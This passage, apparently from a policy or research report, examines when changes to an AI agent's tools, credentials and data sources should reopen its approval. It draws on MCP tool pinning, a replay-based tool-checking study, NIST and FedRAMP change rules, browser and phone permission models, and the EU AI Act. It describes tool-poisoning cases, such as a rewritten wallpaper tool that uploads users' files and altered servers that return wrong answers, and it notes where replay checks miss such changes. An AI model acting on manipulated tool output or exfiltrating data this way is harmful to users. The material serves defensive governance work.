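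Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also stores copies of tool definitions, though mainly so that agents can find tools quickly. Its AgentCore Gateway, which sits between a company's agents and the MCP servers they use, keeps a catalogue of each server's tools by default. AWS's *MCP servers targets* tells customers to synchronise the catalogue whenever definitions change, but describes no step for comparing or approving the new ones. The gateway also synchronises whenever an administrator updates a connection, so someone who only meant to enter a server's new address, as in change B, could bring in new tools too.

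In dynamic mode, the gateway fetches the server's current list of tools during use, so a vendor's changes arrive immediately. The closest option to pinning, which AWS offers for certain servers that require a user to log in, is for an administrator to supply the tool definitions by hand. The gateway then cannot synchronise until somebody removes those definitions.

Refreshing a stored copy therefore renews approval only if the person who does it reads what has changed. ChatGPT's comparison of old and new definitions makes this easier, but an administrator who wants to repair a broken tool can still accept all the changes at once.

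### Changed behaviour behind an unchanged definition

An application that pins a tool's description can still miss a change in what the server does. Bhatt and colleagues give an example that shows this weakness in their own proposal. A user approves a tool called Daily Wallpaper, which has permission to access the internet and change the desktop background. Weeks later, the vendor rewrites the program behind it so that it also searches the user's documents for financial keywords and uploads the matching files. The tool is still labeled version 1.0. If its definition hasn't changed, its fingerprint hasn't either, so the application lets it run.

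As a partial remedy, they suggest adding a fingerprint of the server's API contract, the formal description of the requests it accepts and the responses it returns. The fingerprint would reveal a new required input, for example. But the wallpaper program could search a folder without any change to its contract, and the fingerprint comes from the same vendor who rewrote the program.

ETDI's documentation says that a tool approved only for reading can't start writing after its code changes, because its permissions depend on the original definition. That is true if another system enforces the limit, as when a file-storage service rejects a write made with a read-only token. A program that already has full access to a user's computer may face no such check. In change C, an administrator has removed the limit by issuing a broader key.

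An operator can instead test what the tool does. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) record a tool's responses to a set of generated test calls at approval. Later, they resend some or all of the calls and compare the responses, ignoring details that should change each time, such as timestamps. If the responses differ too much, the application refuses to use the tool.

They first used this method to see how much real tools change. They chose public MCP servers with reputable publishers that they could use without a key, and called only tools that read data. After two servers failed to start, 16 remained, with 59 tools between them. The researchers pinned each server to an exact version and repeated the test calls eleven times over 77 days. Seven tools changed their answers by more than their normal variation, although every server's recorded version number stayed the same:

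- Three were weather tools, which changed because the weather did.
- One recommended pages from AWS's documentation. Its answers drifted gradually until, by day 55, they had nothing in common with the originals by the researchers' measure. Two other tools on the same server didn't change at all.
- Three changed after the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same versions. The servers used a supporting library whose version nobody had fixed, and it now worded its error messages differently.

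The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of these cases. They also excluded three further tools whose answers had changed because of faults or alterations in the test set-up. Eighteen of the 59 tools had returned only errors when the study began, so the researchers learned little from the test calls about what those tools normally do.

The census confirms that a tool's behaviour can change even when its version number doesn't. An operator that runs a server on its own machines could also pin the supporting libraries, which would have prevented the three changes that followed reinstallation. It couldn't do this for a server that a vendor runs remotely.

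The weather tools show a problem with the strict view. If the approved configuration includes a tool's answers, approval reopens whenever the weather changes, but if it leaves them out, the vendor can rewrite the tool's program without reopening approval. A reviewer could exclude only the answers that are supposed to vary, but would then miss harmful changes to those answers.

### A gate that replays test calls

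Chen and colleagues also tested whether such a check would protect a working agent. They gave an agent 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, which tests agents on live MCP servers. The tasks involved servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. They then replaced these servers with altered versions that had the same names and tool definitions but returned some wrong values. They also sent each of the agent's calls to the original server to identify which answers were wrong.

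| Altered servers | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among calls checked | 93 of 1,476 (6.3%) | 20 of 1,159 (1.7%) |
| Tasks with at least one wrong answer | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |

The researchers ran each set-up three times, and the number of affected tasks was the same each time. All 102 refusals in the first run involved tools the researchers had altered, and the gate refused nothing when they used the original servers.

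The remaining wrong answers came from two tools that the test calls couldn't check properly. One calculated the determinant of a matrix that the agent had stored earlier. The test calls referred to matrices that didn't exist, so the original and altered servers gave the same error. The other tool converted several units at once. The software could generate only seven different test calls for it, and none used a conversion that the researchers had changed. More test calls of the same kind would not have helped with either tool.

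By the benchmark's measure, the gate didn't stop the agent from completing any tasks. The agent succeeded at all 16 in every set-up, with and without altered servers. But 93 wrong answers didn't lower that score either, so it can't show that blocking calls was harmless. In one task, the gate blocked all seven of the agent's calls to the altered unit converter, and the benchmark still recorded a success. A language model also rated how fully the agent had completed its tasks, but its ratings were no more informative. They were slightly higher with the altered servers than with the originals, and the same model had acted as both agent and judge.

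With the altered servers, the gate made about 126,000 test calls to protect an agent that made 1,323 calls of its own. A full check can take minutes if a remote tool is slow. A simpler test, which counted any difference between answers as a mismatch, needed only about 8,400 calls and left 22 wrong answers in eight tasks. The researchers chose this test after seeing earlier results, so it may not work as well on other tools.

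Legitimate updates would also set off the gate. In a separate test, a stricter version of the gate refused every legitimate update that changed a tool's answers. The strict view requires this, since somebody would have to check the update and record a new set of answers. But the gate couldn't help that person tell an improvement from an attack.

The gate also cannot detect anything that leaves the answers unchanged. The wallpaper program would pass if it returned the right picture while uploading the user's files. For tools that change things, the test calls are also a problem. Replaying them against the support assistant's ticket server would fill the queue with false tickets unless the vendor provided a separate test copy, which might not behave like the live server.

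### Verdict on the five changes

Under the strict rule, all five changes to the support assistant reopen its approval. Pinning the tool definitions would detect only some of them.

| Change | Would pinning detect it? | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Reworded description | Yes | A comparison of the old and new text |
| B. Moved server | No | A record of the server's address |
| C. Broader key | No | A check of what the new key allows |
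| D. Email tool | Yes, because it has no approved fingerprint | The inventory of tools |
| E. Shared drive | Only if the assistant reads it through a new tool | The inventory of data sources |

For change B, a record of the server's address would be enough, but only because the vendor gave the server a new address. A signed definition wouldn't help, since the signature identifies who wrote the definition, not who operates the server.

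Change D depends on whether the application checks for unapproved tools. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu versions generally leave new apps disabled until an administrator enables them, while the Business version enables them by default. In change E, pinning could block a new tool for reading the drive, but it would not detect folders that people later shared with the assistant's account.

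Change C is the most serious change that pinning does not detect. Some products would at least interrupt the connection. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) says that ChatGPT halts a call to a custom MCP server and asks for a new login if the permissions have changed. But logging in again is not a review, and the support assistant's ticket server uses a plain API key that an administrator can replace without any login. Pinning alone would therefore block the ticket tool over a reworded sentence but allow a key that can read every customer account.

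## The view that only significant changes should reopen approval

Under the strict rule, the support assistant needs a new review whether someone rewords a sentence or gives it access to every customer account. People who manage changes to large computer systems usually have somebody consider each change but reopen the approval only if the change is likely to matter for security or privacy. The EU AI Act also has a threshold, "substantial modification", which depends partly on the purpose for which the system was assessed.

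This view comes mainly from security change management, the practice of recording a system's configuration and controlling how staff alter it. Much of the vocabulary comes from guidance that NIST has published since 2005 on authorising US federal computer systems.

### Baselines, impact analyses and change decisions

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, divides the work into several parts. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* reproduces the current text for companies that sell cloud services to US agencies. (FedRAMP is the federal programme that certifies those services.)

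Under control CM-2, an organisation keeps a baseline configuration, which is a current record of the system's components and settings. It updates the baseline whenever staff install or upgrade a component. The approved configuration of an AI system can serve as its first baseline if the reviewers recorded it.

Under CM-3, an organisation first determines which types of change need formal control. It then reviews each proposed change of those types for its likely effects on security and privacy, approves or rejects it, and records the decision. Members of a Configuration Control Board or Change Advisory Board may make the decision, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* explains.

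To inform this decision, CM-4 requires the organisation to analyse how a change could affect security and privacy before making it. Under NIST's guidance, as reproduced by Open Security Architecture, analysts read the system's design documents and security plans, consider the effects on suppliers, and assess whether the system needs further safeguards.

Suppose the support team proposes change D, the email tool. An analyst compares the proposal with the baseline and notices that the tool could let a stranger's message influence an email to someone outside the company. The board could reject the tool, or approve it on condition that it sends only to staff addresses, in which case someone would check that the restriction works.

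A change-control decision concerns one proposed change. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018) addresses the separate question of whether the whole system needs a fresh approval. An authorising official decides whether the risk of running a system is acceptable and, if so, permits it to operate for a set period under stated conditions. The official can also list events that would trigger an earlier review.

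SP 800-37 defines a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". An earlier draft set a much lower threshold, covering any change with the potential to affect a system's security state. In *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix F*, Philpott (2009) objected that almost anything people do on a computer has that potential, and proposed "likely to affect" as one alternative. He also warned that the definition could discourage people from improving a system's security. Under the current wording, somebody still has to judge whether an effect is likely and substantive.

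### How FedRAMP stopped asking providers to seek permission

FedRAMP certifies a cloud service as a whole. Each agency then uses the same package of security evidence to decide whether to adopt the service, so one assessment can support many approvals. This also complicates later changes, because an update can affect every agency that uses the service.

FedRAMP's *CSP Significant Change Policies and Procedures*, an earlier policy, explains why some updates needed attention. The official had approved the service on the basis of a particular security state, and a significant change was one likely to affect that state. Providers therefore had to submit Significant Change Request. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, which the programme now keeps only for reference, describes the process:

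1. The provider gave the agency's authorising official a security impact analysis, and they discussed the proposed change.
2. Unless they agreed that the change was routine, the provider wrote a formal request and engaged an independent assessor.
3. The assessor studied the request and wrote a plan for testing the change.
4. The official reviewed the request and the plan. The provider could make the change only after the official approved them.
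5. The assessor tested the result, and the official either accepted it or required the provider to fix the problems or restore the previous version.

The official therefore made two decisions, one before the change and one after it. For a small change, the official could accept a letter from the assessor instead of the full plan and report.

In April 2025, FedRAMP's *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard* proposed replacing this process, which it called a "devastating bottleneck". FedRAMP argued that the process delayed new features, raised costs and led providers to run separate versions of their services for government. It also argued that waiting for permission made services less secure by delaying improvements. The draft includes no figures for these effects. The security argument is strongest for changes that fix a weakness and gives little reason to hurry a new connection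 to an outside service.

FedRAMP also argued that an agency that authorises a cloud service accepts that the provider will keep improving it, and that no single agency should block improvements that others could use. *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance*, FedRAMP's draft guidance from the following month, adds that agencies assess a provider's change-management procedures as part of the original decision. On this account, the agency has approved the provider's process for making changes as well as the service's current configuration. A company could approve its support assistant on similar terms, but only if reviewers had examined how staff and vendors would add connections to it.

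FedRAMP released the new process widely in February 2026. According to FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), providers that adopted the process would no longer have to "ask the government for permission to improve their own service" and would instead notify their government customers. Adoption was optional, and FedRAMP hoped that most providers certified under its older Rev5 route would switch by the end of the year.

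### The 2026 decision sequence

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), published in June, sets out the current rules. They already apply to new certifications under 20x, the programme's newer route. Providers on the Rev5 route can choose whether to use them until January 2027, after which existing providers have a grace period until June.

The provider classifies its own changes by working through a series of questions:

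1. Is the change significant? If it isn't, the notification rules do not apply.
2. Would it change the service's certification class, which determines the security controls the service must meet?
3. If not, is it a routine recurring change?
4. If not, is it transformative?
5. If none of these descriptions fits, the change is adaptive.

| Category | Required notice | Independent assessor |
|---|---|---|
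| Certification class change | Outside the notification rules | New assessment |
| Routine recurring | No formal notice | No required role |
| Transformative | Initial plans at least 30 business days before starting and final plans at least 10; further notices within 5 business days of finishing the change and of verifying it | Should review the plans first if they involve security decisions that need human validation |
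| Adaptive | Within 10 business days after finishing | No required role |

Routine recurring changes are the upkeep of a service, such as installing patches, updating firewall rules and refreshing access tokens. Transformative changes are rare and alter the service's risk profile or require major new work. FedRAMP expects most non-routine changes to be adaptive, which means they need some planning beforehand and checking afterwards but do not introduce significant new security risks.

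In the examples involving AI, adding a model to an approved AI service is adaptive if it doesn't expose federal customers' data to new services. Adding an AI capability is transformative if it affects their data in a different way, for instance because the provider integrates a new outside service or trains a model on the data. An agency would hear about the outside service at least six weeks before work began, but might hear about the extra model as late as two weeks after the provider had finished.

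Each notice must explain why the provider chose the category, include its impact analysis and name the person who approved the change. The provider must also keep records of how it classified changes and show them to FedRAMP on request. In an emergency, it can make even a transformative change without notice, but must send the notices and complete the appropriate assessment afterwards.

The assessor has less power than FedRAMP first proposed. Under the April 2025 draft, a provider could not make a transformative change unless an independent assessor agreed. The 2026 rules recommend a review only where a security decision needs human validation. FedRAMP can still require advance approval as part of a corrective action plan, but most providers can proceed after giving notice.

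Only a certification class change therefore requires a new assessment of the service. A transformative change gives an agency time to reconsider its own approval, but the agency has to decide to do so. A company that copied these rules for its AI systems would need to name somebody who reads the notices and can stop a change, because otherwise changes would be recorded but not reviewed.

### Permission warnings in Chrome and Google Play

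Browser and phone makers have to make a similar decision automatically, for users who won't read an impact analysis. When a developer updates a phone app or a browser extension (a small program that adds features to a browser), the new version may need access that the user has not approved. Prompting users about every technical change would annoy them, so the software has to determine which additions matter.

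Chrome uses permission warnings to decide which extension updates need new approval. An extension declares the permissions it needs, and most permissions have a short warning that tells the user what they allow. If an update adds a permission that triggers a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the permission, according to Chrome for Developers' *Permission warning guidelines*. An application that pins tool definitions similarly blocks a tool when its definition changes, but Chrome ignores changes it considers harmless.

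Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, from the open-source project on which Chrome is based, explains that Chrome compares the warning messages for new permissions with those for permissions the user has already granted. Some permissions, such as the one for storage, have no message and never disable an extension. Others add nothing to what the user has accepted. For example, an extension that can read the user's browsing history can already work out the most visited sites, so Chrome doesn't show a separate warning for those.

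The baseline for this comparison is every permission the user has granted and not revoked, even if the current version no longer uses it. A developer can therefore remove a permission in version 2 and restore it in version 3 without disabling the extension for people who installed version 1. The same rule could be risky for an AI agent. If the support team removed the email tool, the IT department connected the shared drive, and the support team then restored email, no one would get a prompt, even though the agent could now send data from the drive to outside email addresses for the first time.

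In June 2014, Google Play, the app store for Android phones, began asking users who installed an app to agree to whole groups of permissions instead of individual ones. Google sorted the permissions it classed as dangerous into 13 groups, according to *Usability versus Privacy instead of Usable Privacy* by Gerber, Volkamer and Renaud. Google said that this would help people make informed decisions.

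The agreement also covered permissions that the app had not yet requested. SecurityWeek quoted Google as saying that an app "may use any of the individual permissions that are part of that group". An app with permission to read a phone's USB storage could gain permission to write to it in a later update, without a prompt. New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner warned that the maker of a camera app could start using the microphone, because the camera and microphone were in one group.

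Google made an exception for a group called "Other", where any new permission required the user's agreement. But Gerber and colleagues found that the update screen did not show this group, so a user could approve an addition without seeing what it was. They also mention a programmer whose sample app gained many more permissions through an update. This confirmed that the gap existed, though they did not measure how many real developers used it.

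Google later tightened part of the arrangement. A developer explained in 2018 in the Titanium JIRA Archive, which holds bug reports for an app-building toolkit, that apps built for Android 8.0 or later no longer received write access to storage automatically with read access and had to request it separately. But according to Mozilla's *Review Permissions usage for Android 8 behaviour changes*, Android would still grant the request without asking the user if the app already had another permission in the same group.

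Chrome and Google both reduced the number of prompts by letting acceptance of one permission cover others. Chrome leaves out a warning when the user has already accepted something at least as broad, whereas Google grouped permissions by subject, so accepting a narrow permission could cover a broader one. An organisation that sorts agent permissions into categories should follow Chrome's approach. It can safely treat access to one folder as already approved if the agent can read the whole drive, but permission to search a drive should not cover permission to share its files, even if both appear under "storage".

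### Agent Reliability Profiles

Some researchers have begun to list significant changes specifically for AI agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a bank should keep a record, or Profile, for each agent it uses. The paper is a working draft from a group led by MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks.

A Profile covers one deployment, including its model, tools, credentials, hosting and accountable owner. It contains a testable claim that the agent works reliably with a stated degree of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. It also records what the agent must not do. A coding agent's Profile, for example, might permit the agent to read code and propose changes but prohibit it from putting them into use.

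The claim has an expiry date and a machine-readable list of changes that end it early. Hsu and colleagues say that these changes would ordinarily void a Profile:

- use of the agent in a new setting;
- a new kind of action with more serious consequences;
- removal of a critical control;
- new ways for agents to delegate work to each other;
- a change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter the behaviour the bank tested.

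Elsewhere they say that new tools and expanded credentials can void or narrow a Profile. The list would also identify changes that need only partial retesting and cosmetic changes that need none. In one example, a vendor releases a new version of the model behind a bank's payments agent. The change is on the list, so the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent.

Hsu and colleagues' sample Profile for the coding agent lasts for one month or until a material change to the model, tools or controls, whichever comes first. The time limit helps when nobody has noticed a change. If a vendor rewrote the program behind a tool without altering its definition, the bank might detect this at the next monthly test. They also suggest a stricter option, in which a Profile lapses after a set number of days unless somebody renews it using fresh information.

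When a bank builds many agents on a shared platform, the platform would have its own Profile, and a material change to the platform would void the Profiles of all the agents that rely on it. BNY, a US bank, reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one platform. To limit this effect, Hsu and colleagues want platforms to track which agents depend on which components, so that an update to one skill voids only the Profiles of the agents that use it.

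No one has yet shown that different banks would apply the list in the same way. Hsu and colleagues leave open which changes need a full new evaluation and which need only limited retesting. They also plan to test whether reviewers agree on an agent's autonomy and the kinds of action it can take. For now, the list helps reviewers know what to look for, but two careful reviewers could still disagree about whether a particular change is material.

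### Classifying the five changes

FedRAMP's rules would apply to the support assistant only if the company offered it to federal agencies as part of a certified cloud service. In that case, the company might classify the five changes as follows.

| Change | Likely category | What could alter the classification |
|---|---|---|
| A. Reworded description | Not significant, or routine recurring | Wording that leads the model to put more customer data in tickets |
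| B. Moved server | Adaptive | A new hosting company that handles much of the customers' data |
| C. Broader key | Routine recurring if treated as a token refresh | Attention to what the new key allows, which could make it transformative |
| D. Email tool | Transformative if it brings in a new outside service that handles customer data | Use of an email service that already handles the same data |
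| E. Shared drive | Adaptive | Federal customers' data on the drive, which could make it transformative |

Change C shows a weakness in the sequence. FedRAMP lists "generating or refreshing API or access tokens" as an example of routine work. Its main tests for routine work are whether staff do it as part of their normal duties, whether it has a major effect on availability, and whether it needs an executive's approval. Installing the broader key could pass all three. The provider asks whether a change is routine before asking whether it alters the risk profile, so if it classified the key as routine, it would never ask the later question.

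A careful provider would probably say that refreshing a token means replacing it with an equivalent one. FedRAMP's description of a routine repair explicitly requires the replacement to be a better version of "the exact same thing". The token example has no such condition, and adding one would remove most of the ambiguity. FedRAMP's 2025 draft guidance also warned against using examples as a checklist, but a busy administrator is likely to use them that way.

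The April 2025 draft instructed providers to use the most serious category that likely applied, choosing among adaptive, transformative and impact-level changes. Under that instruction, providers would tend to classify the doubtful cases in B, D and E as transformative. The 2026 rule on evaluating changes doesn't include the instruction.

The list from Hsu and colleagues would handle some of these changes better. The email tool would void the assistant's Profile, because they rank external communication as more serious than writing to an internal system. The broader key would count as an expanded credential. The shared drive is less clear, because the assistant already has permission to read and would gain no new kind of action. A reviewer would have to notice that the new documents were more sensitive than the help pages, and a Profile records data sensitivity separately from permitted actions.

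### Small changes that greatly widen reach

Critics can object that the categories largely measure how much work a change involves. FedRAMP's tests for a transformative change include major design and development work with its own planning and budget, and extensive updates to security documents. But an administrator can extend an assistant's reach in minutes by connecting an email tool or a shared drive, while replacing the system that manages the company's servers might take a year and leave that reach unchanged.

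The objection is stronger when several small changes combine. Suppose the company classifies both the email tool and the shared drive as adaptive, and each team sends its notice within ten business days of finishing, as the rules require. By the time anyone reads the second notice, the assistant may have been able to email private documents to strangers for two weeks.

Defenders can reply that an impact analysis under CM-4 can measure reach rather than work. Analysts can count the paths in the system as it currently runs and check what a new key allows.

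NIST's definition allows this approach because it is based on how a change affects security or privacy, however small the change is. The passages of SP 800-37 that FedRAMP quotes in its April 2025 draft also let organisations set their own criteria for significance. For systems under continuous monitoring, the passages link reauthorisation to events that raise the risk above the level an official previously accepted. A company could therefore classify a change as significant if it opens a new path from private data to an outside recipient or introduces a credential that allows more than the one it replaces. Changes C and D would then reopen the assistant's approval, as would change E if the assistant already had email.

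The resulting review could be limited to what had changed. In *AI-GRACE*, Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) describe a fictional banking assistant that gains a new source of customers' bills. The bank would repeat its checks on the source's origin, the tool's configuration, hidden instructions in bills, privacy, the supplier and the quality of answers. It could reuse its evidence about payment approvals if the assistant still made payments in the same way. The assistant could not use the new source until the bank had finished the review. Cuneo and colleagues have not tested the method in a real organisation.

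Under this reply, the approach saves less time than intended, since somebody still has to examine the minor changes. Comparing sources, destinations and credentials is still much quicker than a full review, and software could do part of it if the company's inventory were complete. A separate question is whether formal approval of changes prevents failures, which researchers have studied in ordinary software.

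If the company updates its baseline after each accepted change, a long series of small additions may never look large, so gradual growth needs a different comparison. SP 800-53 includes a control, CM-8(6), that adds assessed configurations and any approved deviations from them to the inventory. This record would show much of a system's integration drift, but none of FedRAMP's Rev5 baselines include the control.

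Change management also works best when somebody proposes a change before making it. In change A, the vendor sends no proposal to the company's board. FedRAMP's Class C and D baselines require automated checks for unauthorised components inside a system, but the vendor's server is outside the system. The company would first need a way to detect the edit, such as the fingerprints used in pinning. An analyst could then accept the new wording without reopening the approval if it did not change what the model put in tickets.

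## The view that approval covers a declared purpose and declared limits

On this view, reviewers record what an AI system is for and how far its connections may change before another review. A company can then add a tool or data source without a new review only if the addition fits that declaration. The reviewers who approved the support assistant could have done this, but they instead recorded the connections it had that day.

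Suppose the reviewers had declared that the assistant sorts support requests for staff, may read customers' messages and anything the company has published, and may write only to places that outsiders cannot see. The company could connect its public product manuals without asking anyone, but it could not connect a tool that emails customers. The people running the assistant wouldn't have to estimate how serious each change was, as FedRAMP's categories require, because the reviewers made that judgement when they set the limits.

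Under EU law, the supplier of an AI system writes most of this declaration. Some campaigners and researchers want a regulator or certifier to set limits that the supplier and its customers can't change.

### What counts as a substantial modification

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest requirements to high-risk systems. These are mainly systems used for purposes listed in an annex to the Act, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and systems that serve as safety components of regulated products. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must complete a conformity assessment before selling the system or putting it into use. The assessment checks the system against requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and security. An organisation that uses the system is called a deployer.

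Article 3(23) defines which later changes count as substantial modifications. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by CERRE, a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies, examines how the definition might work in practice.

The definition begins with any kind of change to an AI system. CERRE lists retraining the model, adding external tools or data sources, and revising the model's instructions among the changes that could affect compliance.

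The change must come after the provider has sold the system or put it into use. The timing can be hard to establish, because providers often test a new version on some users of an existing product. A regulator might treat such a test as research or as the release of a modified system.

A change is a substantial modification only if the provider also did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment. Adding the same tool could therefore be a substantial modification of one product but not of another, depending on what each provider had assessed.

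Finally, the change must either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Retraining might affect compliance by making the system less accurate for some groups of people, and new tools might do so by letting it act with less human oversight. Under the Act, the intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. A provider can therefore include limits on connections in the declared purpose.

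Article 3(23) doesn't specify how large an effect on compliance must be. CERRE suggests that regulators look for new functions that raise the risk, or for significant effects on matters such as performance, bias and robustness. It also draws on the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules. Under the Blue Guide, a change is generally substantial if the first risk assessment did not cover it, it introduces a new danger or makes an existing one worse, and the product needs extra safeguards as a result.

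Draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected devices, offers a more specific test. Companies would consider whether an update opens new routes for attack, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. The test suits changes to connections particularly well. For example, adding an email tool to an assistant that reads strangers' messages gives an attacker a way to get data out, even if the assistant's purpose and accuracy stay the same. CERRE thinks the guidance is useful mainly for its method, since the AI Act covers much more than security.

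### Who has to repeat the assessment

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same organisation keeps using the system and never resells it. Under the Blue Guide, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects of the product that the change hasn't affected.

The Article makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to these systems don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. For instance, a system's performance may shift as it learns from users' feedback, as long as it stays within the limits the provider assessed. Connecting a tool isn't learning, so a provider who expects to add tools would have to rely on the more general words in Article 3(23) about foreseen or planned changes.

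Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider. The same happens if the company changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A customer that connected a new data source, without writing any code, could therefore take on a provider's legal duties, including the new assessment.

For that assessment, the customer would need information that only the original provider has. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, lists what the original provider must share where relevant, including technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and technical access for testing. The original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE wants the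 Commission to clarify what form such a restriction should take and whether the provider must also enforce it technically.

Tool suppliers also have duties. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies tools or services for it must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider needs. This would cover a vendor that runs an MCP server for a high-risk system, but not one that makes its tools available to the public under a free and open-source licence. Under the amended Act, breaching these duties can lead to fines.

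The Article doesn't mention notice of later changes, so a provider who wants to know when a vendor rewrites a tool definition should require notice in the agreement. According to CERRE, a customer also doesn't appear to have a direct duty to tell the original provider about a modification.

### Application dates and missing guidance

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The general start date was 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed it, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of purposes, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

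The Act's rules for high-risk systems will cover systems already in use on the relevant date only if their designs change significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their designs change. A recital in the original Act's explanatory preamble treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

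Suppose a provider starts selling a recruitment system in November 2027 and adds video analysis a year later. The addition could bring the system under the high-risk rules for the first time, so the provider would have a strong reason to call it minor.

There is little official guidance for settling such cases. *Article 96* of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, which reproduces a Commission notice, lists them among the planned documents. The Commission's AI Office was still developing them in June 2026, when CERRE was preparing its study. The technical standards are also late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies had by then published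 only one of the standards requested for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

The guidelines may also leave some questions about agents unresolved. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on AI agents, their use of tools or changes in their behaviour while they run.

### A recruitment system, a hospital and an office assistant

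In one of several hypothetical cases CERRE uses to test the rules, a retailer buys a high-risk system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses the system to assess existing employees for promotion as well, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings.

These changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment didn't anticipate them. The Act lists promotion as a separate use, nobody trained or validated the model on the new data, and the video feature could alter the system's performance and risks. Because the retailer made the changes, it would become the provider of the modified system.

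Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for every job it advertises, without adding data or features. Its staff might lower the cut-off for the shortlist on the vendor's settings page, or retrain the model on the past year's applications. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer version. CERRE leaves the classification of all these changes open, because each could change the system's risks while looking like ordinary use or maintenance.

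A declared purpose can help a reviewer catch a change that does not show up in a list of connections. If the retailer extends the system to every job, its tools and data sources stay the same, so a reviewer looking for integration drift would find none. A reviewer who knew that the provider had assessed the system only for entry-level shop jobs would notice the change.

In the hospital case, each supplier stays within its own declaration. Before an operation, System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications. System B uses that estimate when it suggests how much anaesthetic to give. On the ward, System C uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm, with looser thresholds for low-risk patients so that alarms don't overwhelm staff. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds.

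System A's provider then retrains the model on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The provider had declared this kind of update in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the providers of B and C validated their systems against A's old scores. If A now gives some patients a lower score, C may take longer to raise an alarm about them, even though C hasn't changed and A's scores have improved.

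CERRE doesn't settle who would be responsible. The problem is similar to the one with the support assistant, where two reviewers each checked one new connection and missed the path from the shared drive to email. A hospital could partly address it by declaring limits for the links between systems as well as for the systems themselves. For example, it could record the range and distribution of scores that C's provider used to test C, and retest C when A's scores no longer matched them.

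The last case concerns a general-purpose assistant. If a company builds a tool on it that filters job applicants by their CVs, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the assistant a high-risk purpose, even though it hasn't altered the assistant technically. The position is less clear if the company instead offers the assistant to all its employees, and some HR staff use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates but still rank the candidates themselves.

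Tools complicate this further. Suppose the assistant's supplier adds the ability to plan tasks and use outside tools, and the company connects the assistant to internal systems. The assistant might then help select job candidates as part of a larger task, even though nobody had deployed it for recruitment. CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from a system's own behaviour.

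The Commission's draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems partly cover such cases. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they extend to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose. That would help a regulator determine whether the assistant is high-risk, but the regulator would still have to decide whether the supplier or the company was responsible for the change.

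### Broad declarations and missing baselines

A planned change doesn't count as a substantial modification, so a provider has a reason to plan for as many changes as it can. CERRE describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice because it affects who has to reassess the system later.

For example, the support assistant's reviewers might have declared that it could use company information and communication tools to resolve support requests. The email tool and the shared drive would both fit that description, and so would using them together, which could let a manipulated assistant send private documents to strangers. The company could therefore add both without a review.

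One answer is to require providers to assess whatever they declare. A provider can test an assistant with a particular email tool that writes only to existing customers, and with that tool and the shared drive connected together, but it can't test every communication tool that somebody might later connect. An assessor could therefore accept the named tool as a planned change and reject the broader category. But outside assessors examine few of the systems on the Act's list of purposes, mainly those that use biometric data. Other providers generally assess their own systems, so there may be no one independent to object to a broad declaration before the system is in use.

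A long series of small updates can cause a similar problem even under a narrow declaration. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether updates that were each too small to count as a substantial modification together amount to one. For a system's connections, this check would have to compare the current configuration with the one the provider originally assessed.

CERRE presents this check as a backstop and would weigh it against the extra work. It also says that routine changes should generally stay outside the substantial-modification rules, so that companies aren't discouraged from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or input, and they would benefit from a narrow reading of the rules. The study's author took sole responsibility for its conclusions.

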